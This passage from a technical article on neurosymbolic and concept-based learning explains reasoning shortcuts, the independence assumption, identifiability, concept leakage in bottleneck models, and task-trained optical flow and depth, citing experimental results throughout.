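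Logic Tensor Networks normally use products instead, which spread the signal more widely. In this version "$a$ or $b$" becomes $a + b - ab$, and the four readings together score 0.36 rather than 0.38, because the formula treats them as if several could be true at once.

The overview by Marconato and colleagues lists further drawbacks. Two ways of writing the same rule can give different losses. "$a$ and $a$" means the same as "$a$", but if $a$ is 0.5, the product is 0.25. A fuzzy loss can also reach its best value without a definite solution. Another common version of "or" adds the two degrees and caps the result at 1, so "red light or pedestrian" counts as fully true when each has a degree of 0.5. Training with fuzzy logic is also more likely to get stuck in a poor solution that small changes can't improve.

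### Working back from the label

Abductive learning takes the module's most probable reading, finds the closest one that fits the label, and trains the module on the result as if an annotator had supplied it. In the example, the most probable reading is (1, 2), which already has the right sum, so it becomes the pseudo-label and gets all the credit instead of 0.79 of it.

If the sum were 4, the system would have to change the reading (1, 2). Both (2, 2) and (1, 3) differ from it in one digit. A distance that also uses the module's probabilities would favour (2, 2), with 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, over (1, 3), with 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The developer's choice of distance therefore affects which digits the module learns.

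The rule doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be an existing logic program or constraint solver. However, training requires a search for every example, repeated as the module's predictions change. Like fuzzy logic, abductive learning tends to get stuck. A wrong pseudo-label could perpetuate itself, since training on it makes the module more likely to produce it again.

### Sampling and score-function gradients

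A system can also draw a reading at random from the module's probabilities, apply the rule, and set a reward $R$ to 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The update follows $R\,\nabla \log p(c)$, where $c$ is the sampled reading and $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. This is the score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE in reinforcement learning. Its average over many samples is exact:

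$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\big[R\,\nabla \log p(c)\big] = \nabla P(y) = P(y)\,\nabla \log P(y)$$

The average update thus points in the same direction as the one from summation. About 79% of the successful samples in the example are (1, 2), so that reading gets the same share of the reinforcement. The update is scaled down by the factor $P(y)$, which is 0.38 here, so the module learns little from examples it usually gets wrong.

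Sampling works with any rule a computer can run, including a simulator, and doesn't require listing the readings. However, its updates are noisy. For the first image's score for digit 1, the average update is 0.07, but single samples have a standard deviation of 0.27, so it takes many samples to estimate the direction of the update. This gets much worse on longer problems. When the task is to add two four-digit numbers, a module that guesses every digit at random has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting the right sum, so almost all its early samples receive no reward and provide no learning signal.

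### Early leads and independent digits

All four routes use the module's current predictions to decide which reading to reinforce, so small differences at the start can grow. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (Faronius and Dos Martires, 2025) restates a theorem by Zombori and colleagues about networks that assign one probability to each complete reading. If two readings both fit the label, an update increases the ratio of the first's probability to the second's exactly when the first is already more probable. The gradient raises each fitting reading's score by its own probability times $(1/P(y) - 1)$, so the more probable one gains more. The proof covers only a single linear layer followed by softmax, but experiments show the same effect in deeper networks.

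Exclusive-or is a simple case in which chance decides. Let $a$ and $b$ be the probabilities that the first and second images show a 1. If the label says that the digits differ, the probability of the right answer is

$$P = a(1-b) + (1-a)b$$

Its slope in $a$ is $1 - 2b$. If $b$ starts just below one half, training raises $a$, and once $a$ is above one half, training lowers $b$. The module ends up reading (1, 0). If $b$ starts just above one half and $a$ just below, the module ends up reading (0, 1).

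van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, trained a shared reader on this task 20 times, using pictures of zeros and ones. Every run learned to give the right answers, but 11 of them read each 0 as a 1 and each 1 as a 0. The average accuracy was 99.8% on the answers and 45% on the digits, because nine runs read almost every digit correctly and the other eleven almost none.

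The data give no reason to prefer (0, 1) over (1, 0), but DeepProbLog can't represent an equal split between them because it treats the two digits as independent. $P$ reaches 1 only if the module assigns probability 1 to a single value for each digit, so training pushes it towards one of the two readings.

Van Krieken and colleagues prove a general version of this. A module with independent outputs can solve the task while remaining uncertain over a set of readings only if the values shared by all those readings are enough to determine the answer. The set must also contain every combination of the remaining values. For example, if a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, a module that is certain of the red light may be unsure about the pedestrian. But it can't represent being certain that at least one is present while being unsure which. If it gives each a probability of one half,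 the probability of "stop" is only 0.75.

Researchers disagree about how much of the overconfidence the independence assumption causes. The same four researchers had earlier argued, in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024), that the assumption biases training towards confident predictions. In their example, a traffic light never shows red and green together. The loss is lowest when the module is certain that red is off or certain that green is off, even if the data support neither conclusion.

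Faronius and Dos Martires objected that this version of the loss used only valid examples. They trained DeepProbLog on pictures of zeros and ones standing for lights that were off or on, and included forbidden cases with both lights on. The bias did not appear there, but it did in a single network with one output for each of the four combinations, where one output received most of the probability for all three valid cases.

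Van Krieken and colleagues replied that this task has no shortcut for a module that reads each image separately. A forbidden example has only one possible reading, two ones, so the module can learn from it what a 1 looks like. In a valid pair containing a 1, the other digit must then be a 0. In their own runs, the independent model got 99.9% of the answers and 99.9% of the digits right. It learned the digits from task labels alone, although the same kind of model had failed on exclusive-or about half the time.

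The two sets of results are consistent. The independence assumption doesn't create shortcuts, and reading images separately can prevent them, but if a shortcut exists, the assumption keeps the module from representing its uncertainty. Dropping the assumption isn't enough to fix this. On exclusive-or, the network with four joint outputs was still overconfident when trained on the usual loss, with a gap of about 45 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy on the digits. On the traffic-light task, it got 99.9% of the answers right but only 69% of the digits, because the loss treats the outputs for the three valid combinations as interchangeable.

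### Results on digit addition

In the paper that introduced the counting formula, Marconato and colleagues tested how often shortcuts occur when the data include every combination. For each system, they trained models until 30 had nearly the best possible task loss. When the module read both digits jointly, the share of models with a shortcut was 96.7% for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the Semantic Loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. When the same reader processed each image separately, the share was zero for all three systems. Because they kept only successful models, these figures don't show how often training fails altogether.

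Parity of three bits gave a similar result: joint reading produced 100% shortcuts and separate reading produced none. The module can't swap 0 and 1 and still get the right answer, as it can with two-bit exclusive-or, because flipping all three bits changes the parity.

Separate reading is not enough if the data leave out combinations. In a restricted version of digit addition, MNIST-EvenOdd, the only sums are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, and 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9, in either order. Each digit appears, but no even digit ever appears with an odd one. This leaves 35 shortcuts, as the exact search by Takemura and colleagues found. (The appendix to the earlier paper counts seven solutions for each group of digits, but only six satisfy all four sums.)

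The same researchers ran a second experiment with just three pairs of digits (0 and 1, 0 and 2, 1 and 3) and asked for the sum, the product or both. The table gives average F1 scores over ten runs, for the answers and then for the digits. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 100.

| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
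|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Three pairs, sum | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Three pairs, product | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Three pairs, sum and product | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

On MNIST-EvenOdd, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks got nearly every sum right and nearly every digit wrong. DeepProbLog got fewer sums right, so some of its runs had not even learned a shortcut that gives every sum correctly. Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks often used only three digits. For example, a module gets all eight sums right and all ten digits wrong if it reads 0, 1, 5 and 6 as 3; 2, 3, 7 and 8 as 5; and 4 and 9 as 7.

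The result for three sums is more surprising. Only two readings fit these sums: the correct one, and one that reads 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. If the two were equally likely, about half the runs should have found the correct one, but digit scores of zero mean that essentially none did.

The credit formula suggests why. An untrained reader gives roughly the same probabilities to every image. If it starts with equal probabilities for all digits, the three sums give digits 0 and 1 about 34% of the credit each and digit 2 about 18%. Once the reader has shifted in that direction, the sum 2 gives about twice as much credit to (1, 1) as to (0, 2). The reader then starts to read a 0 as a 1, and the other sums force the rest of the shortcut. An early lead can therefore come from the task as well as from chance, and counting shortcuts won't reveal it.

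Products determine different digits than sums do. They determine the 0 but not the 2, because the 2 appears only next to a 0. The Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks never read a 2 correctly. Training on both the sum and the product rules out the wrong readings, and all three systems then learned the digits almost perfectly without digit labels.

### Driving scenes and the ambulance rule

Marconato and colleagues tested the method on real dashcam images by training DeepProbLog on about 16,000 frames from BDD-OIA, with labels for whether the car could move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. The system had to predict 21 concepts, such as green lights, obstacles and lane markings, and fixed traffic rules connected these to the actions. An object-detection network trained on other data processed the images first, so the module did not have to learn visual features from scratch.

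| Training | F1 on actions | F1 on concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concept labels only, with the rules applied afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Even modules trained with concept labels scored only about 60 on the concepts. Some concepts are hard to see, and the researchers found that the annotations for left turns were poor. Training without concept labels lowered the concept score by about 21 points but gave the best score on the actions, so a developer who chose between these systems by task performance would pick the one with the least reliable concepts.

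For some actions, the module trained on action labels alone gave nearly the same set of concepts for every scene, whatever the scene contained.

Because a pedestrian and a red light both mean "stop", a module could learn to confuse them. If $r$ and $q$ are the probabilities it gives to a red light and a pedestrian, the probability of stopping is $1 - (1-r)(1-q)$. Suppose a frame shows a pedestrian but no red light, and the module gives 0.9 to the red light and 0.2 to the pedestrian. The probability of stopping is already 0.92. A small increase in $r$ raises it eight times as much as the same increase in $q$, since the derivatives are $1 - q = 0.8$ and $1 - r = 0.1$. Training on this frame therefore mostly reinforces the false red light.

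This confusion underlies the earlier example of the emergency rule, which Marconato and colleagues apply to an ambulance. They did not test it on a vehicle, and the BDD-OIA scores don't measure this error. The table shows what happens in each case if the module reports every pedestrian as a red light.

| What is on the road | What the module reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule, correct action | Emergency rule, actual action |
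|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Stop | Go |

The car acts correctly in all four cases under the ordinary rule, so no amount of ordinary driving data would reveal the problem. In an emergency, a module that only swapped the two names would do somewhat better, because it would stop when there was both a pedestrian and a red light. But it would still drive on when there was only a pedestrian, and it would wait at red lights with nobody crossing.

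Training on both rules would remove the dangerous part of the confusion, provided the module reads emergency and ordinary scenes in the same way. In an emergency, the correct action is to stop exactly when there is a pedestrian, so the action fully determines the pedestrian concept. The red light would remain undetermined in scenes with a pedestrian, because the vehicle has to stop there under either rule.

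## When the downstream part is learned too

In digit addition and the driving tasks, a programmer fixed the rule before training, and only that rule determined what each of the perception module's outputs meant. In many other systems, the downstream part is also a network, trained together with the perception module. Any consistent assignment of meanings to outputs then works equally well, because the downstream network can learn whichever one the module uses.

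### Two values that swap places

Suppose a module reports whether a traffic light is red or green, and a learned downstream part turns the report into an action. Two solutions fit the data:

| Light in the image | Intended solution | Swapped solution |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Reports "red", car stops | Reports "green", car stops |
| Green | Reports "green", car goes | Reports "red", car goes |

Both solutions always produce the right action, so they have the same task loss, and more driving data can't distinguish them. With a fixed rule, the swap would have shown up in the task loss because every action would have been wrong.

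The module and the downstream part each have four possible tables here. Of the 16 combinations, only the two above always give the right action. Success on the task therefore requires the module to distinguish red from green, but not to name them correctly. For ten digits, there are 10! (about 3.6 million) ways to shuffle the names. Planners with learned internal states have the same ambiguity.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, turn this into a definition. Let $\beta^*$ be the true rule and $\beta$ the learned one, and let $\alpha$ again be the module's remapping. The system has the intended meaning if there is a one-to-one renaming $\psi$ such that

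$$\alpha(g) = \psi(g), \qquad \beta(c) = \beta^*(\psi^{-1}(c))$$

In words, the module renames the true values, and the downstream part undoes the renaming before it applies the true rule. If there are several quantities, each can have its own renaming, and the quantities can also swap positions. The second equation must hold for every combination of values, including those missing from the training data. A system that reaches the best task loss without meeting this definition has learned a joint reasoning shortcut.

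### The enlarged count

The count of shortcuts now runs over pairs of a remapping and a downstream rule:

$$N = \sum_{(\alpha,\beta)} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \bigwedge_{g \,\in\, \mathrm{supp}(G)} \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \Big\} - C$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs that are correct up to renaming.

In a small case, the solutions can be counted by hand. Two images each show a 0, 1 or 2, one reader handles both, and the answer is whether the sum is odd. The downstream part is a table with nine cells, one for each pair of reported values. The reader can't report the same value for 1 as for 0 or 2, because the same cell would then need two different answers. Six possible readers keep all three digits apart, and for each of them the answers determine the whole table. Another six merge 0 and 2 and use only four cells. The other five cells can each hold either answer, so each of these readers works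 with 32 tables. That makes 6 + 6 × 32 = 198 pairs of reader and table, or 396 because the two images can also trade places in the table. Twelve of these pairs are correct up to renaming, and the other 384 are shortcuts.

Bortolotti and colleagues got the same number from an extended version of countrss, the approximate counting tool. Their results for this task are:

| Digits in use | Shortcuts, fixed rule | Shortcuts, learned rule | Learned rule, ignoring unused cells |
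|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 384 | 12 |
| 4 | 63 | 111,000 | 127 |
| 5 | 370 | 116 million | 1,400 |
| 8 | 262,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁰ | 4.2 million |

(The paper describes the second row as digits 0 to 4, but the counts fit only the four digits 0 to 3.)

The third column overstates the problem because most of those shortcuts differ only in cells that the reader never uses. Since the data include every pair of digits, those cells never affect an answer. The last column is a fairer comparison. With eight digits, learning the rule multiplies the number of shortcuts by about 16. The fixed-rule column also counts pure renamings, such as swapping 0 and 2, as shortcuts, while the other two columns count them as correct.

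### When the values can be recovered

The identifiability theorem also holds for learned rules. Under the same conditions, a joint count of zero means every system that reaches the best task loss has the intended meaning. Bortolotti and colleagues note that one of these conditions, extremality, does not hold for all concept-based models, but they show that it holds for most of the architectures they tested.

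Digit addition passes the test when one reader handles each image separately and the data include all pairs. If the reader gave 3 and 4 the same value, the downstream part would receive the same input for 3 + 3 as for 4 + 4, but would need to output 6 for one and 8 for the other. The reader must therefore give each of the ten digits a different value, and the data then determine every cell of the table.

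Training on the parity of a sum doesn't teach the reader to tell individual digits apart, because replacing a 3 with a 5 never changes whether the sum is odd. The reader can merge all the odd digits into one class and all the even digits into another. In general, with one reader and complete data, the reader can merge two values without loss if replacing one with the other never changes an answer.

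Bortolotti and colleagues trained several systems on both tasks, with five runs each. DeepProbLog used a fixed rule, and the others learned theirs. Deep Symbolic Learning (DSL) learns a truth table with fuzzy logic, and the researchers also built a version with probabilistic logic. The self-explaining network has an extra loss for reconstructing the input. None of the systems was trained with digit labels. Before scoring the digits, the researchers matched the predicted values to the true ones as well as possible. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

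| System | Addition, answers / digits | Parity, answers / digits | Digit values never reported, parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 98 / 99 | 99 / 43 | 36% |
| Concept bottleneck | 98 / 99 | 90 / 9 | 66% |
| Self-explaining network | 97 / 80 | 99 / 49 | 1% |
| DSL, fuzzy | 96 / 98 | 94 / 7 | 80% |
| DSL, probabilistic | 91 / 92 | 99 / 7 | 80% |

On addition, most systems learned the digits well without being given the digits or the rule. On parity, both versions of DSL typically used only two of the ten values, which is the simplest solution that fits. When the researchers gave the learned parity rules the true digits, renamed by the same matching, the rules' predictions were about as accurate as chance.

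A system that only comes close to the best possible loss can still fail to learn the digits. The concept bottleneck's loss had a small extra term that encouraged it to use all its values. Without this term, it still scored 98 on addition, but its digit score fell from 99 to 74.

In a third task, each system sorted rendered scenes of two to four objects into three classes, based on the objects' shapes, colours, materials and sizes. The systems that learned the rule scored 99 on the classes and about 20 on the concepts. DeepProbLog, which was given the correct rule, scored 25 on the concepts, so learning the rule was not the main cause of the low concept scores.

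### Correct digits with a wrong rule

A learned downstream part can also be wrong on its own. Bortolotti and colleagues trained the concept bottleneck on parity again, but left out every pair with an even digit first and an odd digit second. On the remaining pairs, a system can output 1 for odd and 0 for even, then subtract the second value from the first. This gives the correct answer for all of them (1 − 0 = 1, 0 − 0 = 0 and 1 − 1 = 0), but for an even digit followed by an odd one it gives −1 instead of 1.

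The researchers then added labels for the digits, examples of the rule applied to true digits, or both:

| Extra supervision | F1 on familiar pairs | F1 on the missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1 |
| Rule examples | 99 | 1 |
| Digit labels | 97 | 40 |
| Both | 97 | 97 |

Digit labels train the module to recognize digits, but if no example has an even digit followed by an odd one, the downstream part's output for that combination is a guess. Rule examples fill in the missing cells of the downstream table, but the module may still output something other than digits, which makes the correct cells useless. A developer who trains both parts therefore has to check both, and accuracy on familiar data won't reveal either error.

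In neural module networks, one module can also learn to do another's job. The modules are small networks with names like "find", "filter" and "count", which the system assembles into a program for each question. To decide how many black dogs a photo shows, the program finds the dogs, keeps the black ones and counts them. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian et al., 2020) compared the modules' outputs with those their names imply, on questions about photographs and about text. After training on answers alone, the intermediate outputs differed from the expected ones, even though the network's layout suggested a clear chain of reasoning. A powerful counting module can learn to find and filter as well, which reduces the pressure on the modules below it to learn their own tasks. A plain sum over the detected objects cannot do this, so it puts more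 pressure on "find" to detect the right ones.

### Leakage through continuous outputs

So far the module could output only definite values, but a continuous output can carry extra information in its decimal places. For example, an output meant to represent only the first of two digits could be 3.5, which encodes a 3 and a 5. A fixed addition rule would not decode the 5, but a learned network can learn to. This extra information is called leakage.

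CycleGAN is an example in which the intermediate quantity is a picture. One network turns aerial photographs into street maps, and another turns the maps back into photographs. Training rewards maps that look like real maps and round trips that reproduce the original photograph. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that the reconstructed photographs contained details, such as features on roofs, that were not visible in the map. The first network had encoded them in the map as a faint high-frequency pattern, which the second had learned to decode. The map looked right, so a person inspecting it would not have noticed the leakage.

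Most research on leakage concerns concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. In these models, one network predicts concepts that people have labelled, such as a bird's wing colour, and another predicts the final answer, such as the species, from the concepts. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe the three original ways to train them. In independent training, the downstream network learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, it learns from the predictions of a finished concept network. In joint training, both networks minimise

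$$\lambda L_c + L_y$$

where $L_c$ is the error on the concepts, $L_y$ is the task loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the concept labels. If $\lambda$ is zero, this is training on task success alone.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes two 2021 studies showing that concept labels do not prevent leakage. Margeloiu and colleagues examined which parts of an image influenced each concept and found that a network could predict a concept accurately while also relying on features unrelated to it. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that when the downstream network receives probabilities instead of yes-or-no values, it can extract information about other concepts or the answer.

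A small example shows how an accurate concept can leak. Take two independent yes-or-no concepts, each true half the time, where the answer is "yes" if at least one is true. Suppose the module reports the first concept like this:

| First concept | Second concept | Answer | Report for the first concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.4 |
| Yes | Either | Yes | 0.9 |

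Rounding the report always gives the correct value of the first concept, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the unrounded number also reveals the answer. The true first concept carries 0.31 bits of information about the answer, while the report carries all 0.81 bits. The concept loss is somewhat higher as a result, since 0.4 is a less confident "no" than 0.1. The module could make this increase tiny by using 0.01 and 0.02 instead, provided the downstream network learned to tell them apart.

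Parisini and colleagues trained models on a task with the same rule and saw this kind of pattern. With $\lambda = 1$, the reports for the first concept also varied with the second concept and the answer. With $\lambda = 0.01$, those reports resembled the answer more than the concept itself. A model trained independently on yes-or-no concepts can't leak by this definition, because its concept network never learns from the task and converting its outputs to definite values removes the decimals.

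Parisini and colleagues attribute leakage to weak concept supervision, outputs with too much capacity, a downstream network of the wrong form, and an incomplete list of concepts. They illustrate the last with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the concept list covers only what the biopsy shows, such as the tumour's grade. The model may learn to encode the spread in its number for the grade. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation may change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

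### How much models leak

Researchers measure leakage by comparing what the reported concepts reveal with what the true concepts reveal. Parisini and colleagues define two scores. Concepts-task leakage is present when

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $C_i$ is the true concept, $\hat{C}_i$ is the reported one, and $Y$ is the answer. Interconcept leakage replaces $Y$ with another concept. In the small example, the first report carries half a bit of information about the second concept, when the true value carries none. They found that both scores predict how well a model responds when someone corrects its concepts.

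*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports these scores for four architectures:

| Architecture | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, which leaves more room for other information. Its leakage scores are about twice those of the standard model, which fits the observation in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that richer representations tend to amplify leakage. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The energy-based model's near-zero scores are misleading because it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts.

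Mutual information is hard to estimate for continuous outputs, and the result depends on the estimator. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested their measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the leakage. The classifier used for the estimate affected its stability, and the number of input features and concepts strongly affected the leakage itself.

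A more direct test uses only concepts that should be irrelevant to the answer. If a classifier can still predict the answer from the module's reported values for these concepts, those values leak information about the answer. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) extends this test to all concepts. It ranks them by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer and adds them one at a time, starting with the weakest. It then checks whether the reported values predict the answer better than the true ones. In one illustration, a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which helps it predict "male".

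Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage isn't always a fault. If the task is to recognise reptiles and the concept list omits scales, a model that uses only the listed concepts can't be accurate. A useful model then needs some leakage, and a leak-free model couldn't fully explain the answer either. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training the model to stay accurate when someone replaces all its concepts with the true values. The argument for allowing leakage is reasonable for an assistant whose users mainly want the right answer. It is weaker where the concepts' meaning matters most, such as in proofs about a driving system, because a proof about the named concepts doesn't cover the hidden information. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model learn misleading correlations, but treats this as a problem of neural networks in general.

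### Naming the values afterwards

If a system is correct up to renaming, a developer might leave the outputs unnamed during training and use a few labelled examples to name them later. The usual method counts how often each reported value occurs with each true value, or computes their correlation, and picks the one-to-one assignment with the best total. Hungarian matching finds this assignment efficiently.

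If the reader has shuffled the digits but makes no other mistakes, nine labelled pictures are enough to correct it, one for each of nine reported values, because the tenth follows by elimination. The developer must also rename the downstream part's inputs in the same way, or the answers will become wrong. Someone who knows that the answers are sums can work out the digits from the learned table without labels. For example, if the table gives 8 when a reported value is paired with itself, that value must stand for 4.

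A fixed rule can reduce the number of labels needed because it links the values, as when reading a 5 correctly also settled how to read a 4. Takemura and colleagues prove that in favourable cases this number grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible mappings, and that labelling every value in doubt is enough even in the worst case.

In their overview, Marconato and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning case that suits this method. An agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem before it reaches a door. Because the order of the two objects doesn't matter, the agent may swap their names. In the single-task experiments they cite, the shortcuts only renamed objects and never merged them, so a few labels could restore the names.

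Naming the module's outputs fails once the module has merged values. If it outputs one value for all odd digits and another for all even ones, the best naming assigns one value to an odd digit and the other to an even digit, so the other eight digits are always wrong. Accuracy can't exceed 20%. The average F1 score can't exceed about 7, because the two named digits score 33 each and the rest score zero. In the parity experiment, the two versions of DSL had digit accuracies of 20% and 22% and F1 scores of 7, so the naming was already about as good as it could be, and more labels would not have helped.

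A few labels can at least reveal the merging. If each of two reported values covers five digits, two random pictures with the same value show the same digit only one time in five. Labelling two pictures for each value would therefore expose the merging 96% of the time. With only one labelled picture per value, no second label could contradict the digit name given to that value.

A module can use all its values and still identify digits poorly, because it can spread pictures of the same digit over several values or use one value for several digits. On the parity task, the self-explaining network used nearly all ten digit values but scored only 49 on the digits after matching. The developer should therefore test the names given to the values on labelled pictures that weren't used to choose those names.

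## Motion, depth and forecasts trained on how they are used

Unlike a digit, a motion, distance or forecast can be wrong by any amount, so it matters how far the output is from the true value, and where. When a known and correct rule adds two digits, reading them correctly always gives the lowest possible loss, and a shortcut can at most match it. But continuous quantities often feed into a cruder step, such as copying pixels between video frames or placing a shop's order before the demand is known. A false value can then give a lower loss than the true one, in which case training will move a module away from the truth even if it starts there.

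### Optical flow trained on video tasks

Optical flow is the motion of each pixel between two video frames. The usual score is end-point error, the average distance in pixels between the estimated shift and the true one. Researchers often measure it on Sintel, a computer-animated film, because the software that renders the film also supplies the true motion.

Xue, Chen and colleagues (2017) built a system called TOFlow in *Video Enhancement with Task-Oriented Flow*. One network estimates the flow, a fixed step uses it to line up neighbouring frames, and a second network combines the aligned frames into an output picture. They first trained the flow network on rendered video with known motion, then trained the whole system to match the correct output picture, without flow labels. For comparison, they also trained a version in which the flow network was frozen after the first stage and only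 the rest was trained.

The tasks included interpolation (creating a missing frame between two others), denoising, and super-resolution (sharpening low-resolution video). Picture quality is in decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better:

| Task | Quality, frozen flow | Quality, task-trained flow | Flow error on Sintel (frozen: 14.1 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 29.09 | 33.53 | Not reported |
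| Denoising | 28.38 | 29.10 | 16.6 |
| Super-resolution | 31.81 | 33.08 | 16.6 |

The pictures improved while the flow error rose by about 18%. Part of that rise may be unrelated to the tasks, because the second stage used real clips from Vimeo, which look different from a rendered film. The gain in picture quality also depended on the flow network. With another design, super-resolution improved by 1.2 decibels but denoising by only 0.004.

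The frozen network's flow was inaccurate. EpicFlow, a conventional method of the time, had an error of only 4.1 pixels on Sintel. It scored 32.02 in interpolation, above the frozen network and below the task-trained one, although its final step for building the picture was different. More accurate motion seems to have helped, but less than training on the task did.

Xue and colleagues explain the advantage with a green triangle that moves across a still black background. To build the middle frame, the fixed step copies each pixel's colour from the place in the first frame that the flow points to. The triangle covers some background in the first frame that is visible by the middle frame. This background's true motion is zero, so a correct flow makes the step copy green from the same position in the first frame, which leaves a ghost of the triangle. The task-trained flow removes the ghost by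 pointing to nearby black pixels, even though the background didn't move. In denoising, a slightly wrong motion can likewise point to a clean pixel next to a noisy one.

From such cases, Xue and colleagues conclude that accurate motion is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for these tasks. Their own example supports a narrower claim, because the true flow also gave a nearly clean picture once they added a mask marking the hidden pixels. The fixed step needs the location of a suitable colour, which matches the motion only where a surface is visible in both frames. Xue and colleagues object that the mask is even harder to estimate than the flow. That is a good practical reason to let the flow depart from the true motion, but it doesn't make the resulting flow a better description of motion.

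On real clips, the flow trained for interpolation was very smooth, even at the edges of moving objects, while the flow trained for super-resolution showed false movement along the edges of textures. Flow trained for one task did not transfer well to another. The denoiser's score fell by about 5 decibels when it received flow trained for super-resolution or for removing compression artefacts. It scored higher with the frozen flow, which was not tuned for either task.

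### Flow for recognising actions

Action recognition doesn't use flow to move pixels, so the flow is less constrained. In *On the Integration of Optical Flow and Action Recognition*, Sevilla-Lara, Jampani and colleagues (2017) started with FlowNet and SpyNet, two networks already trained on labelled flow. They tuned each one on the errors of a recogniser that names the action in a short clip from its flow alone, and kept the recogniser fixed.

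| Flow network | Recognition accuracy, before and after | Flow error on Sintel, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| FlowNet | 56.9%, 59.4% | 8.55, 8.65 pixels |
| SpyNet | 80.9%, 81.5% | 10.72, 10.72 pixels |

Recognition improved a little and the average flow error barely changed. The changes in the flow were concentrated on people. Pixels inside a person's outline changed about seven times as much as those outside (the paper's text calls this an order of magnitude), and pixels within ten pixels of the outline changed nearly six times as much as the rest. An average over the whole image can therefore hide a change in the region that matters for the later task. The Sintel results can't show whether the flow on people became less accurate, because the clips with the people have no measured flow.

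Sevilla-Lara and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a recogniser needs true motion. When they shuffled the flow fields in time, accuracy fell only from 86.9% to 78.6%. When they shuffled the frames before computing the flow, so that it no longer described any real movement, the recogniser still got 59.6% right, against about 1% by chance. When they recoloured the videos, a recogniser working from the images dropped from 85.4% to 34.2%, while one working from flow lost less than three points. They conclude that flow is useful largely because it shows the shapes of moving things without their colours.

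They also compared six existing flow methods and found only a weak link between overall flow error and recognition. The method with the best recognition had a fairly large overall error. Recognition was much more closely linked to error on small movements (a correlation of 0.89) and near the boundaries of moving objects (0.72). Six methods are too few for precise correlations, but the pattern suggests that accuracy still matters in the places the recogniser relies on. This weakens the case against estimating true motion and gives more reason not to score it by average error over all pixels.

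Neither study shows what flow would look like if it had been trained on the task alone from the start. Both began with labelled flow, and Sevilla-Lara and colleagues then tuned it in very small steps. Their recogniser had been trained on the original flow and was kept fixed, so large changes to the flow would probably have made it less accurate.

### Learning depth by predicting another view

Depth is the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel. A network can learn to estimate it from ordinary video, without any measured distances, if its estimates are used to predict one frame from another. Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018), in *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, describe a version called Monodepth2, which later systems still build on. One network estimates the depth of every pixel in a frame. Another estimates how the camera moved to the next frame.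 Geometry then determines where each pixel should reappear:

$$p' \sim K\big(R\,D(p)\,K^{-1}p + t\big)$$

$p$ is the pixel's position in the first frame and $p'$ is its position in the second. $D(p)$ is the estimated depth, $R$ and $t$ are the camera's rotation and shift, and $K$ describes the lens. The symbol $\sim$ means that the last step divides by the distance from the camera. The system compares the colour at $p'$ in the second frame with the colour at $p$ in the first. The difference is the task loss, and training adjusts both networks to reduce it. After training, the depth network works on single images and the camera network is no longer needed.

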